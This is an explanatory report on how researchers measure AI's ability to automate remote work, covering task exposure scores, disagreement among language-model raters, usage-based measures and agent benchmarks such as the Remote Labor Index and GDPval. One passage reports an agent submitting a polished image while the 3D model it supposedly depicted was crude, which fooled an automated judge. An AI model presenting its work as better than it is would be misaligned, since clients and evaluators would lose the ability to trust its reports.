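# Automating remote tasks versus replacing whole remote employees

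## What it means to automate a task, a job and an employee

Remote work is work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, such as bookkeeping, programming and much of human resources. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also work by reading and writing text and operating software, while robots have improved more slowly. The research organization Epoch AI therefore thinks AI might automate a large share of office work before it overtakes people in physical jobs.

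The claims that AI can do a task, that it can do a job, and that an employer no longer needs the employee sound alike but need different evidence. People often infer the second and third from the first. They reason that AI can draft a contract or reconcile two spreadsheets, and that a job is a collection of such tasks, so AI will soon be able to do the job and the employer will not need the person.

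### Tasks, jobs, occupations and employees

A task is a unit of work with an output that someone can describe and judge separately, such as a reconciled spreadsheet or a finished letter. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, the labor economist David Autor (2013) similarly defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. He distinguishes it from a skill, a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. The distinction matters for AI because exams measure skills. A model that passes an accounting exam has shown some capability but has not yet performed an accounting task, such as closing a company's books.

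The standard statistical definitions of "job" and "occupation" come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or is meant to perform, for an employer or in self-employment. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. For example, "benefits analyst" is an occupation, and the post of benefits analyst at one firm is a job.

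Those definitions serve censuses and labor surveys, but studying replacement requires a fuller description of a job. Here, a job is a lasting position in an organization that combines many tasks with duties, authority (such as to approve a payment or open a medical file) and relationships with particular colleagues. An employee is the person who holds such a position. An AI system replaces an employee when it takes over the position and no person does the work or closely supervises it.

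This standard is strict. If an AI system drafts everything but a colleague spends each afternoon checking the drafts, the firm has reorganized the job and still needs a person to do part of it. A position can also disappear without any AI system taking it over. If software shrinks a job to one day's work a week, the firm may give that work to the payroll manager and close the post. The lost job will show up in employment statistics, even though a person does the remaining work.

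### A job as a set of tasks

Older economic models treated labor and machinery as two inputs with fixed roles. Autor objects that the boundary between them moves. Airport kiosks took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped gate agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets. So economists began to model production as a set of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine might perform. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI and jobs* that, in the usual version, a firm gives each task to whichever costs less. Worker and machine can substitute for each other within a task, but one task cannot substitute for another. A car without brakes is unfinished, however well its chassis is welded. As AI improves or gets cheaper, firms give it more tasks.

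Technology rarely takes over a whole job at once, and the economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), finds it more informative to ask which activities a technology suits than whether an occupation is "safe". But he worries that people then treat the job as a checklist and cross off the tasks one by one, although the remaining tasks may expand or new ones may appear.

Researchers studying the United States mostly take their list of tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network. The Department of Labor sponsors this free public database, which replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1998. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, it has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, each a sentence or so long. Much of the information comes from people who hold the jobs and from experts on the occupation. The database is updated in parts.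 For example, the August 2026 release updated 218 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

Autor uses O\*NET but calls himself only moderately comfortable with it. The database assigns the same tasks to everyone in an occupation, although people with the same title may do different work. It also gives a static picture of work that keeps changing. Surveys that asked German workers about their activities showed that most of the change in tasks between 1979 and 1999 happened within occupations. Shifts of employment between occupations accounted for much less.

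O\*NET has also lacked a direct measure of remote work, which a future release will add. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, inferred it from other survey answers. They ruled out remote work for an occupation if its average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people every week, or if most of its workers worked outdoors every day. They estimated that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46 percent of wages.

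Epoch AI counted tasks instead. It had GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET as remote or not, and the model labeled about 34 percent remote. Only 13 percent of occupations had remote labels on all five of their most important tasks. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the difference from Dingel and Neiman's estimate is that the pandemic lowered the standard for adequate remote service, and Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could do from home in an emergency. For example, doctors can see patients by video for a few months, but that doesn't make medicine a remote job. The share of work that *could* be remote also differs from the share that employers offer as remote, which *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) tracks through nearly 600 million job postings.

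### An invented example: the benefits analyst

Consider an invented employee, a benefits analyst who works from home for an invented American firm of 400 people. The analyst looks after the firm's health insurance and retirement plans, reports to the head of human resources and has no assistant. The job description lists ten tasks:

1. Reconcile each insurer's monthly invoice with payroll deductions.
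2. Enter enrollments and changes when people join, leave, marry or have children.
3. Answer employees' questions about their coverage.
4. Check retirement contributions after every pay run.
5. Assemble the data for federal and state filings.
6. Prepare the guides and slides for the yearly enrollment period.
7. Compare the firm's plans with those of similar employers.
8. Model the cost of proposed plan changes.
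9. Keep the benefits chapter of the staff handbook up to date.
10. Write a quarterly report on costs and use of the plans.

In a typical 40-hour week, these tasks take the analyst about 26 hours. The other 14 go to problems like the following. On Monday, the dental insurer's invoice includes three people who left in the spring. Reconciling it takes an hour, and finding the cause takes most of the afternoon because the payroll team had changed a code without telling anyone. On Wednesday, an employee writes in distress because the insurer has refused a form to insure a newborn that was submitted two days late. The analyst knows from a similar case last year that the insurer's account manager sometimes makes exceptions if the request arrives before the end of the month, and gets the head of human resources to approve a request. On Thursday, the finance director wants the cheaper health plan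 and the head of human resources wants to keep the current one, and each asks the analyst for a cost model based on different assumptions. The analyst sets up a call to settle which assumptions to use. Both the analyst and the hours are invented, so they are not evidence about real offices.

The tasks do resemble real ones. O\*NET OnLine's *Compensation, Benefits, and Job Analysis Specialists* covers an occupation that had 107,000 employees in 2024 and median pay of $78,210 in 2025. Its 22 tasks include administering insurance and pension plans, analyzing costs and helping to maintain personnel records and handbooks. Others, such as negotiating collective agreements, would never come up at a small firm without a union. In a separate section on working conditions, 95 percent of respondents report using email every day, 86 percent report daily telephone conversations, and 67 percent report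 daily face-to-face discussions. O\*NET does record that these specialists spend their days dealing with other people, but most of this is outside the task list.

### Four claims about what AI can do

The analyst example helps distinguish four things people may mean when they say that AI can automate a job.

| Claim | What it means for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Task claim: AI can do a given task | Given the invoice and the payroll file, an AI system produces a correct reconciliation |
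| List claim: AI can do every task on the job's list | Given the right files and instructions each time, it does all ten tasks well enough |
| Position claim: AI can hold the position | The firm could leave the post to an AI system for a year, with nobody doing or closely supervising the work |
| Adoption claim: employers do replace people | Firms with such a post actually give it to an AI system in place of a person |

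"Drop-in remote worker" is one popular name for a system that would make the position claim true of remote jobs in general.

Much of the evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use them to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The system tested is now often an AI agent, a language model that works through many steps with tools such as files, a browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). An agent could open the dental invoice, write a short program to compare it with payroll, and save a list of the differences. Doing that correctly on a benchmark would support the task claim, and doing all ten of the analyst's tasks correctly would support the list claim. In neither case would researchers have observed an AI system holding a position.

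Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, criticizes task-based studies for not carefully distinguishing full from partial automation of a job. Most estimates of which work AI could take over rely on what current systems do. Schaal instead tries to score how open a task is to automation in principle, using features such as the amount of training data available and the need for tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. A claim about what AI can do therefore needs a date, or a statement that it holds in principle. For example, systems released two years from now might be able to hold the analyst's position even if this year's cannot.

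### From the task list to the employee

The step from the list claim to the position claim looks short. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The task list captures the work.
2. AI can do each listed task to the required standard.
3. If AI can do each task separately, with the inputs supplied, it can do them together inside a firm over months.
4. An employer needs nothing from an employee beyond performed tasks.

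*Therefore AI can replace the employee.*

The conclusion follows if all four hold. If any one fails, the conclusion is unsupported but might still be true for another reason. For instance, the firm might give the one task that AI does badly to its insurance broker and leave the rest of the position to an AI system.

Someone who denies that the list captures the work has to identify something the position needs that no item covers. Possible examples are Monday afternoon's search for the changed payroll code and Thursday's call. A defender of the premise can answer that finding the cause of an error is part of reconciling an invoice, or that the firm should write a longer list. The dispute is partly about how broadly to read a task description and partly about whether any list, however long, could name in advance what will need doing.

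The premise about performance is the easiest to test. One listed task that AI fails by the employer's actual standard is enough to show the premise is false. That standard allows some mistakes, since human analysts make them too, but it may be stricter than a good average. If AI gets 19 in 20 reconciliations right and nobody can tell which one is wrong, a person may have to recheck them all, and is then still doing the work. Such test results go out of date quickly, because a new model may pass where the last one failed.

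A critic can accept every benchmark score and still reject premise 3. In a test, somebody has already chosen the task, gathered the files and written the instructions. At the firm, the analyst has to notice problems that nobody has assigned, decide which of five requests can wait, and remember in October what the broker promised in March. *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*, a Windfall Trust brief on conflicting measurements of how much remote work AI can automate, includes the objection that one study used only self-contained tasks with little need for tacit or contextual knowledge. To reject premise 3 on this ground, a critic would have to name an ability that only continuous work in an organization requires, and show that AI agents lack it. The natural reply is that finding a file and setting priorities are tasks too, so an agent good enough at tasks will also do them.

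Someone can reject the last premise without claiming that AI would fail at any task. The firm may want someone who will take responsibility for a late federal filing, or whom an employee will trust with news of a serious illness. If so, an AI system could produce every output the analyst produces and still leave the firm without something it was paying for. The defender has to show either that employers do not need these things or that they can get them elsewhere, such as from a manager who signs the filings or a software vendor that accepts liability in its contract.

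A sound argument that AI can replace an employee establishes only feasibility, meaning that someone could build a system able to do the work. Whether AI does replace the employee also depends on adoption, meaning whether employers actually use the system. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots to build cars in Japan but used far fewer in India, where it had the same technology available but wages were only about a tenth of Japanese ones. Factors other than prices can also hold adoption back. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize the prevailing estimates of which jobs AI could affect for assessing feasibility while ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is.

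Adoption can also precede feasibility. The 400-person firm might dismiss its analyst because its managers believe an AI system can do the job, then discover at the next filing deadline that it can't. A layoff that an employer attributes to AI is therefore evidence of what the employer expected. Seeing who does the work afterward shows whether the system can do the job.

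## How task exposure scores are built and what they measure

Many claims about how many jobs AI could affect come from exposure scores. An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's listed tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially. To produce one, people or language models read O\*NET's short task descriptions and label each one, without testing an AI system on the tasks themselves.

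The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. "GPT" in the title means both "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention like the steam engine that spreads through the whole economy.

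### The rubric and the raters

Eloundou and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Raters had to picture a worker of average expertise with a laptop. They also had to assume a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. They then chose among these labels:

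- **E0, no exposure:** the model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone would halve the time, as it might for translating a letter or summarizing a medium-length document.
- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would, such as a tool that searches a firm's own records.

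Another label, E3, covered tasks that needed image capabilities, and the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis. For the invented benefits analyst, updating the handbook chapter would probably be E1. Answering employees' questions about their coverage would more likely be E2, because the model would have to look up each person's plan.

E2 is a generous label. One of the rubric's examples is negotiating contracts, on the grounds that each side could write down its view and a model could resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to accept the new tool. Another is prescribing allergy medication, even though, according to the rubric, a human still has to make the final decision. A task can therefore count as exposed even if a person must remain involved.

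Human raters and GPT-4 each applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly labeled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks, and the researchers then applied those labels to 19,265 tasks. GPT-4 labeled every task directly. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. That matters because "execute sales or other financial transactions" is part of the work of both a casino cashier, who works in person, and an online merchant.

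People and GPT-4 agreed about 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1, but chance could account for most of that agreement. Each gave the label to only about 15 percent of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22. They agreed more closely on whether a task had any exposure at all, with 82 percent agreement and a correlation of 0.65.

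### From labels to alpha, beta and zeta

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task labels. The researchers calculated it in three ways, which differ only in how much credit E2 tasks receive. In the table, E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of tasks with those labels. The example occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 6 are E1, 8 are E2 and 6 are E0.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 |
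|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (α) | E1 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta (β) | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (6 + 4)/20 = 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Zeta (ζ) | E1 + E2 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Someone could use the same 20 labels to report that the occupation is 30, 50 or 70 percent exposed. A beta of 0.50 could describe either an occupation where a chatbot speeds up ten tasks and does nothing for the other ten, or one where all 20 tasks could be sped up, but only with additional software.

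An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. For the occupation averages in the table, the researchers gave tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. With 10 core tasks among the 20 in the example, alpha would be 0.40 if all six E1 tasks were core and 0.20 if all six were supplemental. Neither weighting scheme measures how long a task takes or how much the job depends on it. The researchers admit that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

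The study's best-known estimate, made in 2023 using beta, is that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the measure. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49 percent did when the researchers also counted other generative models and software. The 2024 version in *Science*, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated the corresponding shares of jobs at 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent.

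In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how the number of exposed workers changes with the credit given to E2. Using GPT-4's 2023 labels, they counted 5.5 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much unbuilt software should count today. That seems right for software that nobody has built, but data can settle some of the 2023 cases. Looking up recent facts on the internet was an E2 example then, but Mouchel and colleagues assume in their 2026 rubric that a general chatbot can browse the web.

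### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean a job is 90 percent gone

The rubric measures how much AI speeds up a worker who is still there. Suppose nine of the benefits analyst's ten tasks are E1, so alpha is 0.9. The ten tasks take 26 hours of a 40-hour week, and for simplicity each takes 2.6 hours. Halving the time for nine of them saves 11.7 hours and leaves 28.3 hours of work. The saving could be larger, since E1 means AI cuts the time by *at least* half. But even if AI did all nine tasks with no help, 16.6 hours of work would remain, with 2.6 hours for the tenth task and 14 hours for problems that no item on the list covers.

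When Eloundou and colleagues checked their labels, they found that their criterion, halving the time a task takes, corresponded closely to a model being able to perform the core of the task or nearly all of it. A high score is therefore some evidence that AI can do much of the work in each task. It is weak evidence that AI can do each listed task to the required standard, because the rater imagines a worker who supplies the files, gives the instructions and corrects the result. It doesn't support the other premises in the argument for replacing the employee, including the premise that the task list covers the employee's work, since the score is calculated from that list.

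The researchers defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them, and they did not forecast when firms would develop or adopt the technology. GPT-4 gave 86 occupations, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries, a zeta of 100 percent, but the researchers warned that such scores do not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. They also doubted whether occupations divide entirely into tasks, and wrote that if the division misrepresents most work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

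A speed-up can still lead to job losses. If ten analysts each had 28 hours of work left a week, there would be enough work for about seven, and a firm might dismiss three. It would be less likely to do so if cheaper analysis led managers to ask for more of it.

### Old scores in new places

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from Cohere Labs, criticizes the 2023 scores less than how others have used them. Studies of which workers need help still rely on the scores, often without the original caveats. The review finds that the scores are limited by when, where and how they were made, and that these limits compound when a study applies the scores to another country years later.

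The most obvious limit of these scores is that they go out of date, since few people now use a model that can handle only 2,000 words. One solution is to rate the tasks again. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee that scores occupations at five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to agents. Mouchel and colleagues publish a system that updates its ratings as new evidence arrives. Seven language models receive recent news and research about a task, divide the task into parts, and label it according to the part that takes the most time.

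The update raised some scores and lowered others. In the version also adjusted to match records of AI use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters, who have to work in real time, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The new scores are more current, but they still measure whether AI can halve the time a task takes, and no outside group of people has checked whether the new labels are right.

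Exposure scores are also limited by place, because O\*NET describes American jobs. A Danish study could use the 2023 scores only for occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international classifications, and a British study had to assume that British and American occupations were equivalent. Matching occupational titles lets researchers apply the scores abroad, but it can't show that the tasks are the same in both countries. O\*NET also has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose labor AI systems depend on.

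Finally, the scores treat tasks as separate. Lund and colleagues point to newer models in which AI takes over a chain of neighboring steps, so the order of tasks affects which jobs change. To use these models, researchers need to know which tasks depend on which, and a list of tasks does not contain that information. Job postings and workflow studies could supply some of it, but would miss work that nobody has written down.

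Other researchers add information about workers. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and found some that they did not want automated, regardless of what AI could do. Manning and colleagues combined exposure with savings, age and transferable skills, and found that workers in highly exposed occupations were often relatively well placed to adapt. These studies show where workers may resist automation and who could cope with losing a job, but not whether an employer will replace anyone.

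### Different raters, different scores

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 score identical task descriptions using the 2023 rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on the labels fell as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's account of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. One model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51 percent that way. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives economists' exposure as 10 percent when scored by GPT-4, just over 50 percent by GPT-5 and 80 percent by Claude.

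Progress in AI might explain why GPT-5 gives economists a higher score than GPT-4 did, but it can't explain most of the disagreement among three models of about the same generation. One likely cause of that disagreement is the E2 label, which depends on what software a rater finds "easy to imagine". Mouchel and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared their ratings with the 2023 ones. GPT-4 had put 41 percent of tasks in the classes that needed software or image capabilities, while the seven models they used put only 12 to 24 percent there. Most of the seven rated tasks as directly exposed more often than GPT-4 had.

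The choice of rater also affects research that uses the scores. Yin and colleagues found that estimates of AI's effect on county employment could change from clearly negative to slightly positive depending on the rater, which is a problem for any study of whether exposed occupations have lost jobs. They also object that the method is circular, since a language model is judging what language models can do. Rating the tasks again with a newer model would not solve this. If the average score rises, researchers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from better AI and how much from a rater that tends to give higher scores.

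The usual way to reduce dependence on a single score is to use several raters. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) carries the disagreement among nine language models through to its labor-market estimates, so readers can see how much a result depends on the rater. Another way is to combine different kinds of score. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues found existing scores only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. A combination of several explained about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations. But nine models can all make the same mistake, and a combination that predicts unemployment well might do so for reasons largely unrelated to AI's abilities.

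Asking raters more specific questions may also help. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) scored how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward for doing well. Their raters first gave a zero to tasks that needed a body, about 44 percent of the total. They then scored the rest on eight properties, such as whether a computer could check the result and whether developers could simulate the setting cheaply. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest. Musicians and chief executives, who rank high on the 2023 scores, ranked low.

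Three language models gave these occupations very similar scores, with correlations of about 0.97 between the main rater and each of the others. This agreement shows that the index is consistent, but not that it is correct. The index is closer to the question of replacement, because developers use such training to make a system perform a task on its own. But it is a judgment about what developers could train, and a firm would still have to find the training worth paying for. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that it does not predict net employment.

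### Measuring what people use AI for

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried a different fix in March 2026. Its measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if it has a beta score of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings and also appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight, and "augmentative" use, where a person works on the task with Claude's help, gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

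In the example with 20 tasks, suppose all tasks take equal time and five of the 14 exposed tasks appear in the records, two as automation and three as augmentation. Observed exposure would be (2 + 3 × 0.5)/20 = 0.175, compared with a beta of 0.50. Anthropic found similarly large gaps in real occupations. For computer and mathematical work, theoretical exposure was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure.

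This measure replaces guesses about what AI could do with evidence of what people use it for. For example, raters had labeled authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The measure also separates automation from assistance, which the 2023 scores do not. But it still depends on the old ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task GPT-4 labeled E0 in 2023 scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it.

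Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that people in computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment, but their kind of work accounts for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business use. Researchers can correct the mix of occupations by reweighting the records to match the workforce, but they can't correct for which tasks people in each occupation bring to Claude, because no representative survey records AI use in that detail.

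Low observed exposure may just mean that people use another product or have not started using AI. In a survey launched in April 2026, respondents told Anthropic (2026) that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed measure for their occupation suggested. High observed exposure is also hard to interpret, because a record of use doesn't show whether the result was good enough or who checked it. Yin and Ogut conclude that such records capture AI's help to its users more directly than they capture the replacement of workers. For example, if a firm eliminates a job and moves the work to another system, the former employee's conversations stop.

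### The case for exposure scores

Defenders can reply that much of this criticism concerns a use the scores were never meant for. Eloundou and colleagues wanted to learn whether language models were relevant to a few occupations or to most of the economy, and to show that a model could rate many tasks efficiently. Testing AI on real assignments is slow and requires experts in each field. Labeling 19,000 short task descriptions covers nearly every occupation, including many that nobody would pay to test.

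Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* says that detailed data on how workers use AI and how firms introduce it do not exist, and it calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement. Until such data exist, it says, the scores can suggest where AI is entering the labor market and help governments decide where to direct support.

Later use of AI partly supports the defenders. Anthropic found that the 2023 ratings had classed 97 percent of the tasks observed in its usage reports as at least partly exposed. The ratings were much worse at finer distinctions. Mouchel and colleagues took only tasks classed as exposed and paired those that appeared in Anthropic's measure with those that did not. The 2023 score favored the task that appeared about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Mouchel and colleagues'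 own ratings did so 64 to 67 percent of the time. A government could reasonably use scores of this quality to decide which occupations to study first, but they would be of very little use to the 400-person firm in judging whether an AI system could take over its benefits analyst's post.

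## Tests that give AI a complete assignment

Researchers can directly test whether AI does a task to the required standard by giving it the work. In several recent benchmarks, an AI agent receives a brief and some files, works without help, and hands in a product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or an animated film. Evaluators then judge whether it is good enough. Unlike an exposure score, the result depends on what the agent produced, but it also depends on which assignments the researchers chose and how the evaluators judged the work.

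### Where the assignments come from

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists mostly of past freelance projects. Its developers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought these from freelancers they recruited on the online marketplace Upwork. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the 240 projects, which include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

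For its benchmark GDPval, OpenAI had experts write 30 new tasks for each of 44 occupations. The occupations involve a lot of computer work and come from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two other benchmarks and gives example tasks. In one from GDPval, the agent has to answer a question about a retirement plan for a government agency, much as the invented benefits analyst might for the 400-person firm.

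APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks, and Mercor then used language models to make them harder. The agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,490 tasks for *Agents' Last Exam* with help from more than 250 experts, who contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the software a professional would use. Most tasks require both operating programs with a mouse and keyboard and writing commands or code.

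Researchers had to leave out some kinds of work so that they could score the results. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's rank in search engines, and projects that required dealing with other people. Sun and colleagues wanted outputs that a computer could check. Reproducing an existing game is suitable, but they give "design a role-playing game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task because there is no correct answer to compare the output with. An employer who wants a new game has no finished copy to provide, so this requirement excludes part of what game designers are paid to do.

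### Who decides whether the work is good enough

RLI's evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems, because nearly all the work failed in the first round, and evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree.

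In GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. The AI's work might be usable even if it loses, or contain a serious error even if it wins. Brand and Burnham do not know how much the experts judged the work as a paying customer would and how much they relied on superficial features.

The other two benchmarks rely mainly on automated grading. Mercor has a language model check each APEX-Agents answer against a list of facts, while Sun and colleagues compare the agent's output with reference files or a rubric that the agent cannot see.

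Automated judging is cheaper, but it failed when the Center for AI Safety tried it on RLI. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, the judge was an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. Its developers adjusted it until it passed about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, as human evaluators had. They then tried it on two newer models:

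| Model | Projects passed by people | Projects passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center for AI Safety says this is because checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which AI agents still do badly. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but it can't show how much of their work a client would accept.

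The problem is probably smaller when the judge only has to check a figure against a known answer. But OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

### Rising scores and better test conditions

When RLI appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent. The two figures may differ because a few projects had no evaluation. Thirty-eight successes would be 15.8 percent of 240 projects and 16.1 percent of 236.

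Some of the increase may come from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Agents tested in mid-2026 had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, for tasks that needed it, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent criticized each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

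Better conditions can't explain the whole increase. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even though the developers had already lengthened the time limit and installed more software. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 worked under much the same conditions, and Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high. Measuring precisely how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the conditions would require running an old model in the new setup.

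Scores on Agents' Last Exam have also risen. In June 2026, the best combination of model and software passed 24.0 percent of tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the hardest of the three difficulty levels, Sun and colleagues found an average pass rate below 1 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which includes models from the autumn, with 45.9 percent. That leaderboard covers 122 public tasks in a revised version of the benchmark, so different tasks may account for part of the increase.

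### Why scores from the same month differ so much

In February 2026, when Brand and Burnham compared three of the benchmarks, the top scores ranged from 4 to 74 percent:

| Benchmark | Average human time | What the agent receives | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Relevant files only, with web access | 74% (60% wins, 14% ties) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Relevant and irrelevant files, no web access | 30% |
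| RLI | 29 hours | Relevant files only, with web access | 4% |

These scores are now several model generations old. Even at the time, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 might beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent. But the spread in the scores still shows how much a score depends on the test.

Task length does not explain the differences. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its top score was well below GDPval's. Within RLI, AI did no worse on projects that took people longer.

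The type of product matters more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, while RLI's mostly call for visual or audio work, such as videos, floor plans and 3D models, which language models handle less well than text. GDPval's instructions are also clear. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of professional work, reports that expert graders rated 89 percent of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Mercor, by contrast, designed its tasks to be hard for AI and hid the relevant files among irrelevant ones.

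The agents' tools also affect the scores. RLI's Linux desktop could not run Photoshop, so agents had to use less capable programs. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would have done better on APEX-Agents by writing ordinary code than by using its 79 special tools. The benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, so comparing their scores cannot show how much each difference matters.

Each of these scores is therefore a success rate on one sample of work, not the percentage of remote work that AI can do, and researchers disagree about what to sample. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because many ordinary tasks don't justify paying for the best models. Their benchmark covers 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law. That is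 a reasonable way to follow the most advanced AI, but the 400-person firm would learn little from it about its benefits analyst's work. GDPval's tasks are closer to that work, although experts wrote them for the test.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Employers can avoid much of this sampling problem by testing AI on the work they need done. Epoch AI did so in the Epoch Automation Reports, which grew out of an experiment by one of its researchers, Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the experiment, in which Ho tried to hand over parts of the job to AI and it failed every task.

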